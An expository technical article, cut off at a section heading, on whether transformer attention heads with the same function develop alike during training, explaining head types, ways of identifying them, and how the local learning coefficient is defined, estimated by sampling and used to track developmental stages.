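# Whether network components with the same function develop along similar training trajectories

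## What it means for two components to develop alike

A neural network's weights are random numbers when training begins. Its parts share one design but do different jobs by the end of training. Researchers want to know whether parts that end up with the same job developed in similar ways, and whether the way a part developed is enough on its own to identify its job. Most of the evidence concerns attention heads, which are small units of the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

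### Transformers, heads and training

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer computes these probabilities in layers. Each position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes little more than the token at that position. Each layer adds to that vector.

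Attention heads are the units within a layer that move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a head as reading from the vector at one position and writing to the vector at another. The head's attention pattern determines where it reads. At every position, the head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that position and all earlier ones. Ordinary transformers also have layers that process each position separately. Researchers often study "attention-only" models, which lack these layers, because they are easier to analyze.

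The weights of the network are the adjustable numbers that determine what each head reads and writes. Training changes them a little at a time so as to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. For a text of $K$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_K$,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log p(t_{k+1}\mid t_1,\ldots,t_k),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. At one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

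Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and can later measure any attention head at any checkpoint. They also repeat training from different random starting points, called seeds, with everything else the same. Trott (2025) pointed out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two runs.

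### Four types of head

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies a tiny attention-only transformer over some 50,000 training steps. The network has two layers of eight heads each and about three million weights in all. The paper sorts the sixteen heads into four types.

Two of the heads are previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. In "the cat sat", such a head at "sat" attends to "cat". One is a current-token head, which at "sat" attends to "sat" itself. Two are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which an induction head raises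 the probability of "sat". The other eleven are multigram heads, which mainly help to predict memorised sequences. Some sequences are unbroken, such as "Chamber of Commerce", and others have gaps, such as "prevent" followed some way later by "from".

Induction heads and multigram heads both complete patterns, but an induction head follows a rule that works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. The multigram class also includes every head that fits none of the other types, including some that specialise in closing brackets and one in phrases from news reports.

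An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the text "a b c a b", the right continuation is "c". The previous-token head at "c" reads the "b" before it and writes into the vector at "c" a record that amounts to "preceded by b". In the later layer, the induction head at the second "b" attends to the position with that record and copies "c" into the prediction. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit. The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the token to copy and the second occurrence of its predecessor initially share no information. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which examines the same two-layer transformer, notes that several heads of each type can cooperate.

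### How to tell what a head does

The cheapest method is to look at the attention pattern. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott scores a head for previous-token attention by

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \cdots + a_n}{n-1},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of its attention that the head, at position $i$, gives to the token just before. The score is simply the average share of attention that goes one token back. The usual test for induction heads feeds the network random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measures how much attention goes to the token that came next the first time round. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 such sequences of 128 tokens and names a head an induction head above a score of 0.3, and a previous-token head above 0.5. These cut-offs are conventions, and a head at 0.29 is hardly a different thing from one at 0.31.

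A second method is ablation, which Olsson and colleagues compare to knocking out a gene. The researcher removes the head's output, or replaces it with either its average over many texts or its output on an unrelated text, and records how much the loss rises.

A more detailed test identifies which tokens the model predicts worse without a given head's usual output. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and sorted those tokens by the kind of pattern they completed. They labeled each head by the most common pattern. For one head, bracket-like patterns accounted for 98% of the affected tokens. Another head got the same label even though these patterns accounted for only 23% of its tokens, and most of its tokens were unexplained until the researchers inspected them by hand.

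These methods can disagree, partly because where a head reads and what it does with the material are separate computations, as Elhage and colleagues stressed. Two heads may therefore attend alike but have different effects. Olsson and colleagues found two such heads in a 40-layer model. One scored 0.75 on the induction attention pattern and 0.89 on copying, which measures whether a head raises the probability of the token it attends to. The other scored 0.85 on the attention pattern but only 0.20 on copying, and it helped with translation.

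Ablation has the opposite problem, because its effects spread to everything downstream. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, reduced its accuracy on an induction test from 4.05% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads did no harm. The starting accuracy was low, but a drop is expected because induction heads rely on the output of previous-token heads. Someone judging by this effect alone would mistake the eight for induction heads. Ablation can also fail to reveal a head's function if another head compensates for the loss by doing the same work.

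A component's functional label is sometimes correct but too coarse. In the smallest Pythia model, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) identifies a candidate previous-token head that attends even more strongly to the previous word when that word settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. Sometimes researchers can clearly identify a head's attention pattern without knowing its function. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what their current-token head does, while *Embryology of a Language Model* counts it as part of the induction circuit.

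The four types rest on more than one criterion. Attention patterns define the previous-token and current-token heads, while the multigram label is based on ablation and on the tokens affected. A finding that heads of one type develop alike could change under different definitions of the types.

### Whose trajectory, and similar in what way

A component trajectory follows one fixed head across checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), for example, selects a head at the end of training and traces it back through earlier checkpoints. In a model with 160 million weights, the share of the head's attention on the relevant word rose from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.849 at step 3,000 and 0.934 at the end of training.

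A function trajectory records how strongly the network performs a function at each checkpoint, whichever head performs it. Trott's curves are function trajectories because they plot the highest previous-token score that any head reaches at each checkpoint. A function trajectory can differ completely from the trajectories of individual components. Suppose one head does all the induction until step 20,000 and another does all of it afterwards. The function trajectory stays flat, while the first head's trajectory drops sharply and the second's rises sharply. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found something similar in three larger models that each use about a billion weights to process a token. The first heads to show the induction pattern and the final ones overlapped by only about a third. Researchers usually label heads at the end of training, so "the trajectory of an induction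 head" normally means the history of a head that finished as one, whatever it did before.

"Similar" needs the same care. Two trajectories may have the same level (the values are close), the same shape (they rise, peak and dip in the same order and proportion) or the same timing (the turning points fall at the same steps). Here are three invented heads, on some arbitrary measure:

| Training step | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
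|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Head C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Curve A jumps to 8 and settles at 6, and B has the same shape but is delayed by 10,000 steps. C is a steady ramp to the same final level, so a measurement at the end of training could not tell the three apart. The Euclidean distance across checkpoints is 9.4 between A and B and 5.9 between A and C, which makes A closer to the ramp than to its own delayed copy. Correlation gives the same ranking, with 0.48 for A and B and 0.78 for A and C. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on whether the comparison is meant to capture shape or timing, since it is wrong only for shape.

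Correlation also ignores level and scale, so adding ten to every value of a curve, or doubling them all, doesn't change its correlation with another curve. In Trott's results, trajectories from different seeds of one model size correlate at 0.99 on average, and those from different sizes at 0.95, even though larger models reached higher peaks. Trott therefore measures onset, slope and peak separately, which seems the right approach.

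### Three claims

The idea that components with the same function develop alike can mean at least three things:

1. Heads of one type in one network share a component trajectory.
2. A function appears on the same schedule in different networks.
3. A head's trajectory reveals its type.

Trott's evidence concerns the common schedule. Across nine seeds at each of four model sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text. This timing is impressively regular, but we can't tell from a curve of the strongest head at each checkpoint whether two previous-token heads in the same network developed alike.

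Components of the same type can share a trajectory without that trajectory revealing their type. If a network has four previous-token heads and four induction heads, and all eight follow exactly the same curve, then heads of each type develop alike, but nobody could identify a head's type from its curve better than chance. Similarity within a type means that the type determines the curve, but inferring the type from the curve requires that no two types share one.

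The example is plausible because induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so the two might well strengthen together. In Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, the counts of induction, previous-token and current-token heads all passed their milestones at the same checkpoint, about 6 billion tokens into training. Some of that agreement may be an artefact, because the previous checkpoint was at about 1 billion tokens, and milestones passed at different times between the two would appear simultaneous. In OLMo 1B, however, the count of induction heads passed its milestone at 23 billion tokens, current-token heads at 52 billion and previous-token heads at 117 billion.

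Components of the same type also do not necessarily develop alike just because their trajectories identify their type. If some induction heads peaked early and others late, and no other type of component had either curve, the trajectory would identify an induction head even though induction heads did not all develop alike.

Wang and colleagues conclude that "heads which compute differently, develop differently". Taken literally, this means that a head's type can be identified from its trajectory. This is the most useful of the three claims, since it would let researchers sort heads without inspecting each one, but it is also the easiest to establish by accident. If the curve is a head's previous-token score, and the label "previous-token head" comes from that same score at the last checkpoint, then the curve already contains the label. A fair test needs a measurement that is not based on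 attention patterns. Wang and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and the groups they obtained from its curves closely matched the head types.

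## The learning coefficient of a network and of a single head

Some small changes to a trained network's weights spoil its predictions, and others have no effect. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly the set of harmless changes shrinks as the standard for "harmless" gets stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of a network's complexity. They adapted it from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models where many different weight settings give identical predictions. Counting the weights would not help track development, because the count stays the same throughout training.

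### Volume near a minimum

Suppose that the weights $w^*$ are a local minimum of the loss, so that no nearby weights do better. Let $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than $t$. (With one weight, "volume" means length, and with two it means area.) The LLC is

$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}.$$

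Three simple losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how this works:

| Loss | Weights with loss below $t$ | $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ | $\mathrm{vol}(t/2)/\mathrm{vol}(t)$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | from $-t^{1/2}$ to $t^{1/2}$ | $2t^{1/2}$ | $2^{-1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | from $-t^{1/4}$ to $t^{1/4}$ | $2t^{1/4}$ | $2^{-1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | a disc of radius $t^{1/2}$ | $\pi t$ | $2^{-1}$ | 1 |

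The valley of $w^4$ has a flatter bottom than that of $w^2$. At $t = 0.01$, the weight can range from −0.32 to 0.32 for $w^4$, compared with −0.1 to 0.1 for $w^2$. Halving $t$ removes 16% of the range for $w^4$ and 29% for $w^2$.

Because the logarithm is to base 2, the LLC can be read in bits. One bit picks out half of a region, so a region that is $2^k$ times smaller takes $k$ more bits to specify. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Each halving takes one bit for $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and a quarter of a bit for $w^4$.

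If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, a network with $d$ weights would have an LLC of $d/2$. Estimates for real networks are far lower because many combinations of weights can change with little or no effect on the predictions, and a weight with no effect at all adds nothing to the LLC. Lau and colleagues trained ten copies of a two-layer transformer of the same design as the one Wang and colleagues studied. It has 3.36 million weights, so $d/2$ is about 1.7 million, but the estimates were a tiny fraction of the weight count and varied little between seeds. For a network with 1.86 million weights that recognises handwritten digits, the estimate was around 1,000.

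The LLC doesn't depend on a valley's steepness either. The loss $100w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$, since the factor of 100 cancels in the ratio of volumes. Lau and colleagues also proved that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. This is an advantage over measures based on curvature, because one can often rescale two adjacent layers in opposite directions without altering any predictions, and a good measure of complexity shouldn't change when that happens.

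"Complexity" has a restricted sense here. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight and blends a simple function $f_1$ with a random lookup table $f_2$:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x).$$

At $w = 0$ the model computes the lookup table, and because $w^8$ is tiny for small $w$, the weight can move a long way before the output changes noticeably. The LLC there is 1/16. At $w = 1$, where the model computes the simple function, it is 1/2. The LLC measures how precisely a model's weights must be set, which can differ from how hard the resulting function is to describe. Lau and colleagues consider their example contrived and think the two may be closer in real neural networks, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, so a head with a low LLC isn't necessarily following a simple rule.

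### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

It is hard to measure a volume in three million dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample weights near the checkpoint and look at how much worse they predict. Their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\,\big],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples of data, $\beta$ is a number known as the inverse temperature, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over weights $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

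$$\exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the second makes weights far from the checkpoint unlikely. The localisation strength $\gamma$ controls how strongly the second term does this.

The link to volume is short enough to give here. Leave out the localisation term and suppose that $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ is proportional to $t^\lambda$. The amount of volume at an excess loss of exactly $t$ is then proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$, and the average excess loss among the sampled weights is

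$$\frac{\int_0^\infty t\cdot t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}\,dt} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. For example, the loss $w^2$ has an average excess of $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

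1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Draw a small batch of data, record the loss on it, and compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Change the weights by
$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big[-n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\big] + \eta,$$
where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the batch, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\epsilon$ in each weight.
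4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, often from several independent starts, or chains.
5. Average the recorded losses, usually without the earliest ones, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by $n\beta$.

In step 3, the gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the localisation term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling at a minimum.

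The inverse temperature determines how much excess loss the samples typically have. Raising it confines them to weights that predict almost as well as the checkpoint. According to the theory behind the estimator, $\beta$ should be $1/\log n$, but Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that researchers often choose other values because the sampler works better. They compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial because it affects how fine a structure in the loss the estimate can reflect.

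The localisation strength $\gamma$ determines how far the samples spread. In a direction where the loss is flat, each weight strays from its starting value by about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.07 at the value of 200 that Wang and colleagues used. If $\gamma$ is too small, the sampler can drift into a different valley with a lower loss, and if it is too large, the localisation term outweighs the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

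Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples are still bunched around the checkpoint when the run ends, so the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate, sometimes to infinity.

### One head, or one kind of text

Wang and colleagues changed the definition in two ways so that it could describe a part of a network. The weight-refined LLC splits the weights into those of one component, $v$, and all the others, $u$. It measures the volume of settings of $v$ alone, with $u$ fixed at its checkpoint value $u^*$:

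$$\mathrm{vol}_V(t) = \text{volume of } v \text{ near } v^* \text{ with } \ell(u^*,v)-\ell(u^*,v^*) < t.$$

The rest of the definition is unchanged, including the loss, which is still that of the whole network. The sampling changes only in step 3, where the researcher discards the part of each update that would alter $u$. In the transformer that Wang and colleagues studied, sampling one head varies only that head's roughly 33,000 weights, or 1% of the total.

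This invented example uses two heads and four draws at one checkpoint, where the loss is 3.20 and $n\beta$ is 30. Real runs use hundreds of draws.

| | Losses of four draws | Mean | Excess over 3.20 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.61, 3.72, 3.66, 3.69 | 3.67 | 0.47 | 14.1 |
| Head B | 3.38, 3.41, 3.45, 3.40 | 3.41 | 0.21 | 6.3 |

Halving a small remaining error would take roughly 14 more bits of information about the weights of head A, and roughly 6 more for head B.

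The LLCs of separate heads don't have to add up to the LLC of the network. For the loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$ at zero, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 on its own, but the pair also has an LLC of only 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. The sum can also be smaller than the joint LLC. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ at zero, changing either weight alone has no effect, so both weight-refined LLCs are zero, but the LLC of the pair is 1/2.

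In the second of these losses, if $w_2$ stays at zero while training moves $w_1$ from 0 to 1, the loss as a function of $w_2$ changes from a flat line to $w_2^2$. The weight-refined LLC of $w_2$ therefore rises from 0 to 1/2. A head's curve can likewise change because of what happens elsewhere in the network, which complicates the use of these curves as component trajectories.

The data-refined LLC keeps all the weights free but replaces the training text with another distribution, such as computer code. The gradients in the sampling, the losses in the average and the loss at the checkpoint then all come from the new data. Wang and colleagues also used the predictions of a smaller, one-layer transformer in place of real text, so the loss measured how much the two models' predictions differed.

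The two refinements can be combined by sampling only one head's weights and computing the loss only on code. This measures how precisely those weights must be set to predict code. An induction head should matter a good deal for this task because programs keep repeating variable names, while a head that has memorised phrases from ordinary prose should matter less.

### Checkpoints on a slope

The definition requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never at one, because the loss is still falling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem is probably worse for data-refined estimates, since there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on a mixture of texts to be at a minimum of the loss on code alone.

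Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, worked out what happens in the extreme case of a loss that is a straight slope with gradient $g$. The samples drift downhill, their average loss falls below that of the checkpoint, and the estimate is

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, this comes to $-4.5\lVert g\rVert^2$. A negative value makes no sense as a count of bits. Real losses also have curvature, which adds a positive contribution, so a slope may lower the estimate without making it negative. A reader then couldn't detect the error from the estimate alone.

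One reason the estimates might still be sound comes from Chen and Murfet, who break the distribution of text into patterns ranked by prominence and prove, under certain assumptions, that the weakest patterns barely affect LLC estimates. In effect, the estimate describes the loss for a simplified version of the text. A checkpoint could be close to a minimum of that loss even if the network still has much to learn about the full text. The argument seems most convincing late in training, because early on the network is still learning the prominent patterns too.

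Cai's own response is to estimate $\lambda$ from the variance of the samples' excess losses, a method Toru Imai proposed in 2019. In the idealised case above, this variance is $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so multiplying it by $(n\beta)^2$ gives $\lambda$. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the method doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint as a baseline. But researchers measure losses on small batches, and the random choice of batch adds variance of its own. Cai therefore evaluates each sampled set of weights on several independent batches and subtracts the variance between batches at the same weights, which can only be noise.

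In a test on the loss $w^2$, where the true value is 0.5, the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58. The finite step size explains most of the remaining gap, since the exact value for that sampler is 0.55. Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to recognise handwritten digits. The averages over the five were:

| Pass through the training data | Usual estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
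|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40th | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100th | 373 | 559 | 228 |

The usual estimate was negative for the first eight passes. The three columns also have different shapes, which is a bigger problem for comparing trajectories. The usual estimate rises from start to finish, the uncorrected variance falls, and the corrected variance falls and then recovers. Batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at the 40th pass, enough to hide the recovery.

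However, a straight slope also biases the corrected version, making it too high by exactly as much as it makes the usual estimate too low. The late recovery appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localisation strength, but it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the variation in loss. Cai therefore presents the measure as a scale-dependent diagnostic rather than an LLC. In the network experiments, Cai tested only one design on one simple task and did not study attention heads.

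Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate a volume directly, without needing long sampling runs or a checkpoint at a minimum of the loss. They start at a checkpoint, pick a random direction, and find the distance $r$ at which the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a fixed threshold. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always a minimum of the divergence. For a network with $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions.

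Because of that exponent, when $N = 1{,}000$, a direction in which the distance is 10% longer contributes over $10^{41}$ times as much to the average, and random draws nearly always miss the few directions that dominate it. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain method gives volumes that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from information that Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so a larger estimate is nearly always more accurate. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of random initial weights landing in the trained network's neighbourhood is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

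Their volume tends to shrink during the training of a language model, which fits the idea that complexity grows. It doesn't replace the LLC, though, because it measures the size of a region at one chosen threshold, whereas the LLC describes how that size changes as the threshold goes to zero. Lau and colleagues also point out that a volume can change under coordinate changes that leave the LLC the same. These drawbacks may well be acceptable for studying checkpoints in the middle of training, since the volume doesn't require the network to be at a minimum.

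### Unknown true values and arbitrary settings

The best evidence that the sampling works comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose exact learning coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues randomly generated over 500 such networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates agreed well with the theoretical values. They had to tune the sampler separately for each size, using smaller steps and longer runs for larger networks.

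No exact values exist for transformers, and mathematicians are only slowly solving more cases. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds that researchers could use to check estimates for some small nonlinear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish with the exact value, but only for models with two parameters. It also notes that it is hard to judge whether a sampling run is long enough without a known value for comparison.

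This leaves researchers to choose settings without knowing the right answer, and their choices vary enormously. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the same $n\beta$ of 30 as Wang and colleagues, but a localisation strength 20,000 times weaker:

| | Localisation strength | Step size | Draws discarded per chain | Draws kept per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
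| Wang and colleagues, language model | 200 | 0.001 | 0 | 200 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Lau and colleagues, image classifier | 1 | 0.0000002 | 2,700 | 300 |

Different networks need different settings, so the table doesn't show that anyone chose badly. Lau and colleagues advise discarding draws until the loss levels off, but Wang and colleagues discarded none. This is probably a minor issue, because with their step size and localisation strength, the pull towards the checkpoint moves the sampler a tenth of the way back at every step, so it should settle within a few dozen steps.

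The strong localisation matters more. The true LLC ignores how steep a valley is, but the estimate does not. For a loss of $hw^2$, the formula gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta h}{2n\beta h+\gamma},$$

which equals the correct 1/2 only when $\gamma$ is negligible. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, a steep valley ($h = 100$) counts for 0.48 and a shallow one ($h = 0.1$) for 0.015. The estimate thus behaves roughly like a count of the directions steep enough to resist the pull. A head's curve could rise because its valleys became steeper, with no change in its true LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) confirms that the effect is not just theoretical. When its experiments varied only the sampler on one trained model, the estimated LLC changed in proportion to the logarithm of the localisation strength.

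In practice, researchers try many combinations of settings and check whether the sampler is working properly. Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the recorded loss becomes flat, because even a gentle upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. They also tune the step size with a test of numerical error borrowed from an older sampling method. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows the choice by first finding settings that reproduce the known values for a deep linear network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling for a related measure, sweeps over all three main settings at several checkpoints and then inspects the loss records at every checkpoint. It leaves the best way to tune the sampler to future work.

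A better sampler may help more than better tuning. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares several samplers on deep linear networks and scores them partly on how often they rank pairs of networks correctly, because many applications need only relative values. It then estimates weight-refined LLCs for the heads of a four-layer attention-only transformer over training. Plain SGLD produced inconsistent curves, but RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight to its recent gradients, produced consistent ones. Wang and colleagues list no such adaptation among their settings. Their curves may still be stable, since their network was smaller and their settings were different, but recomputing them with the newer sampler would be worthwhile. Even consistent curves could be inaccurate, since a sampler can make the same error every time.

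Wang and colleagues believe that if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true value is higher too, but they do not vouch for the values themselves. This belief has some basis within a single checkpoint, where all heads share the same baseline loss, so an error in the baseline moves every estimate by the same amount. In the invented example, a baseline that was wrong by 0.01 would shift both heads' estimates by 0.3 and leave the gap of 7.8 unchanged. Errors from slopes and from localisation can differ between heads and so change the order, because they depend on each head's own gradient and on the steepness of its own valleys.

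Comparing trajectories requires more than the right order at each checkpoint. Even if two heads kept the same order throughout, a changing bias could add a peak to one curve or flatten a dip in the other. Interpreting the shape of a curve therefore means assuming that the errors stay fairly steady over training, and Cai's digit networks show that they don't always.

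## How a whole network's learning coefficient changes during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of whole networks during training, before anyone had estimated it for single heads. One of these networks was a language model with the same two-layer design that Wang and colleagues later studied head by head. Its LLC rises, falls and rises again, and Hoogland and colleagues used these turns to divide training into stages.

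### Five stages in a small language model

A stage boundary is a plateau in the LLC curve. To find the plateaus, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve and compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly late in training. Some plateaus are peaks or troughs. Others are pauses in a longer rise, where the slope approaches zero without reaching it, so the researchers have to decide how close is close enough. The method gave five stages:

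| Stage | Training steps | LLC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Two first-layer heads start to become previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
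| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | noisy | None found |

The evidence for the first two stages is fairly precise. Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with a count of how often each token follows each other token in the training text. The mismatch was smallest around step 900, at only 0.3 above the lowest possible value, on the same scale as the loss. Deleting the model's information about token positions made almost no difference until that point, but did increasing harm afterwards. This makes sense, since a model that uses only the current token doesn't need its position.

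One measure of how much LM4 benefits from earlier text is its loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th. This difference fell as the induction heads formed, meaning the model benefited more from earlier text. In a passage from a Harry Potter book, the model got better at completing "Dursley" when the name had already appeared once.

The order resembles what Olsson and colleagues found by comparing fully trained models of different depths. Their models without attention layers learned which token follows which, and their one-layer models learned short patterns with gaps. The two-layer model seems to learn both before it learns induction.

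The LLC's fall during LM3 is harder to explain, because the loss is still improving and two heads are developing a new function. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interactions between heads, but they don't identify a mechanism. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared with all five seeds they tried, so the fall is not specific to one run. However, it may partly depend on the sampler. When Wang and colleagues re-estimated the curve with a slightly higher $n\beta$ (30 instead of 23), the fall flattened out on several kinds of text. They thought the new setting was a more likely cause of the flattening than the texts.

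### Networks that get simpler

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on a regression task. Each sequence contains input-output pairs that follow a linear rule, plus some noise, and the model must predict the next output. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

During the first 1,000 steps (stage LR1), the model learned to predict roughly zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000 (LR2), while the LLC rose. The LLC then fell markedly until step 320,000 (LR3 and LR4), although predictions on typical sequences kept improving.

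Many of the weights that rescale the network's final vector went to zero, so the model's output came to depend on only a handful of that vector's entries. Weights that affect only the other entries then no longer matter, which should lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the LLC's fall. As the network became simpler, its predictions also got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

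*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) shows more clearly what heads do while the LLC falls. It studies a one-layer transformer with two heads that learns to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The LLC rises steeply for the first hundred or so steps, then levels off while both heads copy numbers from partly overlapping ranges. Finally, it falls as the heads divide the numbers between them, each copying from its own ranges.

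This division was visible in the heads' weights. Another measure of complexity, the summed rank of the matrices that describe the two heads, also fell. The LLC fell even without weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights and might otherwise have caused the simplification.

When the lists contained numbers that were closer together, the LLC fell further and the heads ended up with opposite roles. One copied numbers from the whole range, and the other slightly suppressed them. The two heads had similar functions at first, so a whole network's LLC can fall while its parts become more different.

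Using the LLC to detect such changes has some problems, though. The LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head, which can't divide work between heads. In a model with three heads, one head switched from copying to suppressing at around step 5,900 without a noticeable change in the LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals tested only three seeds of their main model.

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early on and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies this in two-layer networks that learn to add numbers modulo 53 (so that 50 + 10 gives 7) from 40% of the possible sums. On average over 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak while the networks still did badly on unseen sums, then fell as they improved. Accuracy on the training sums barely changed during the fall, even though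 the LLC estimates used only those sums.

The paper interprets the fall as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one. It also derives a formula for the LLC of the final solution, $\lambda = K(3p-1)/2$, where $K$ is the width of the hidden layer and $p$ is the modulus. The measured values grew linearly with both, as the formula predicts.

The formulas don't explain the fall. With $K = 1{,}024$ and $p = 53$, the general solution should have an LLC of 80,896, while the paper's formula for memorising solutions gives at most 27,136. For the interpretation to hold, the general solution would need the lower LLC. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the memorising formula treats the first layer's weights as frozen and so omits their contribution. Still, the evidence for a fall comes from the measured curves and not from the theory.

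### Why a rise is expected

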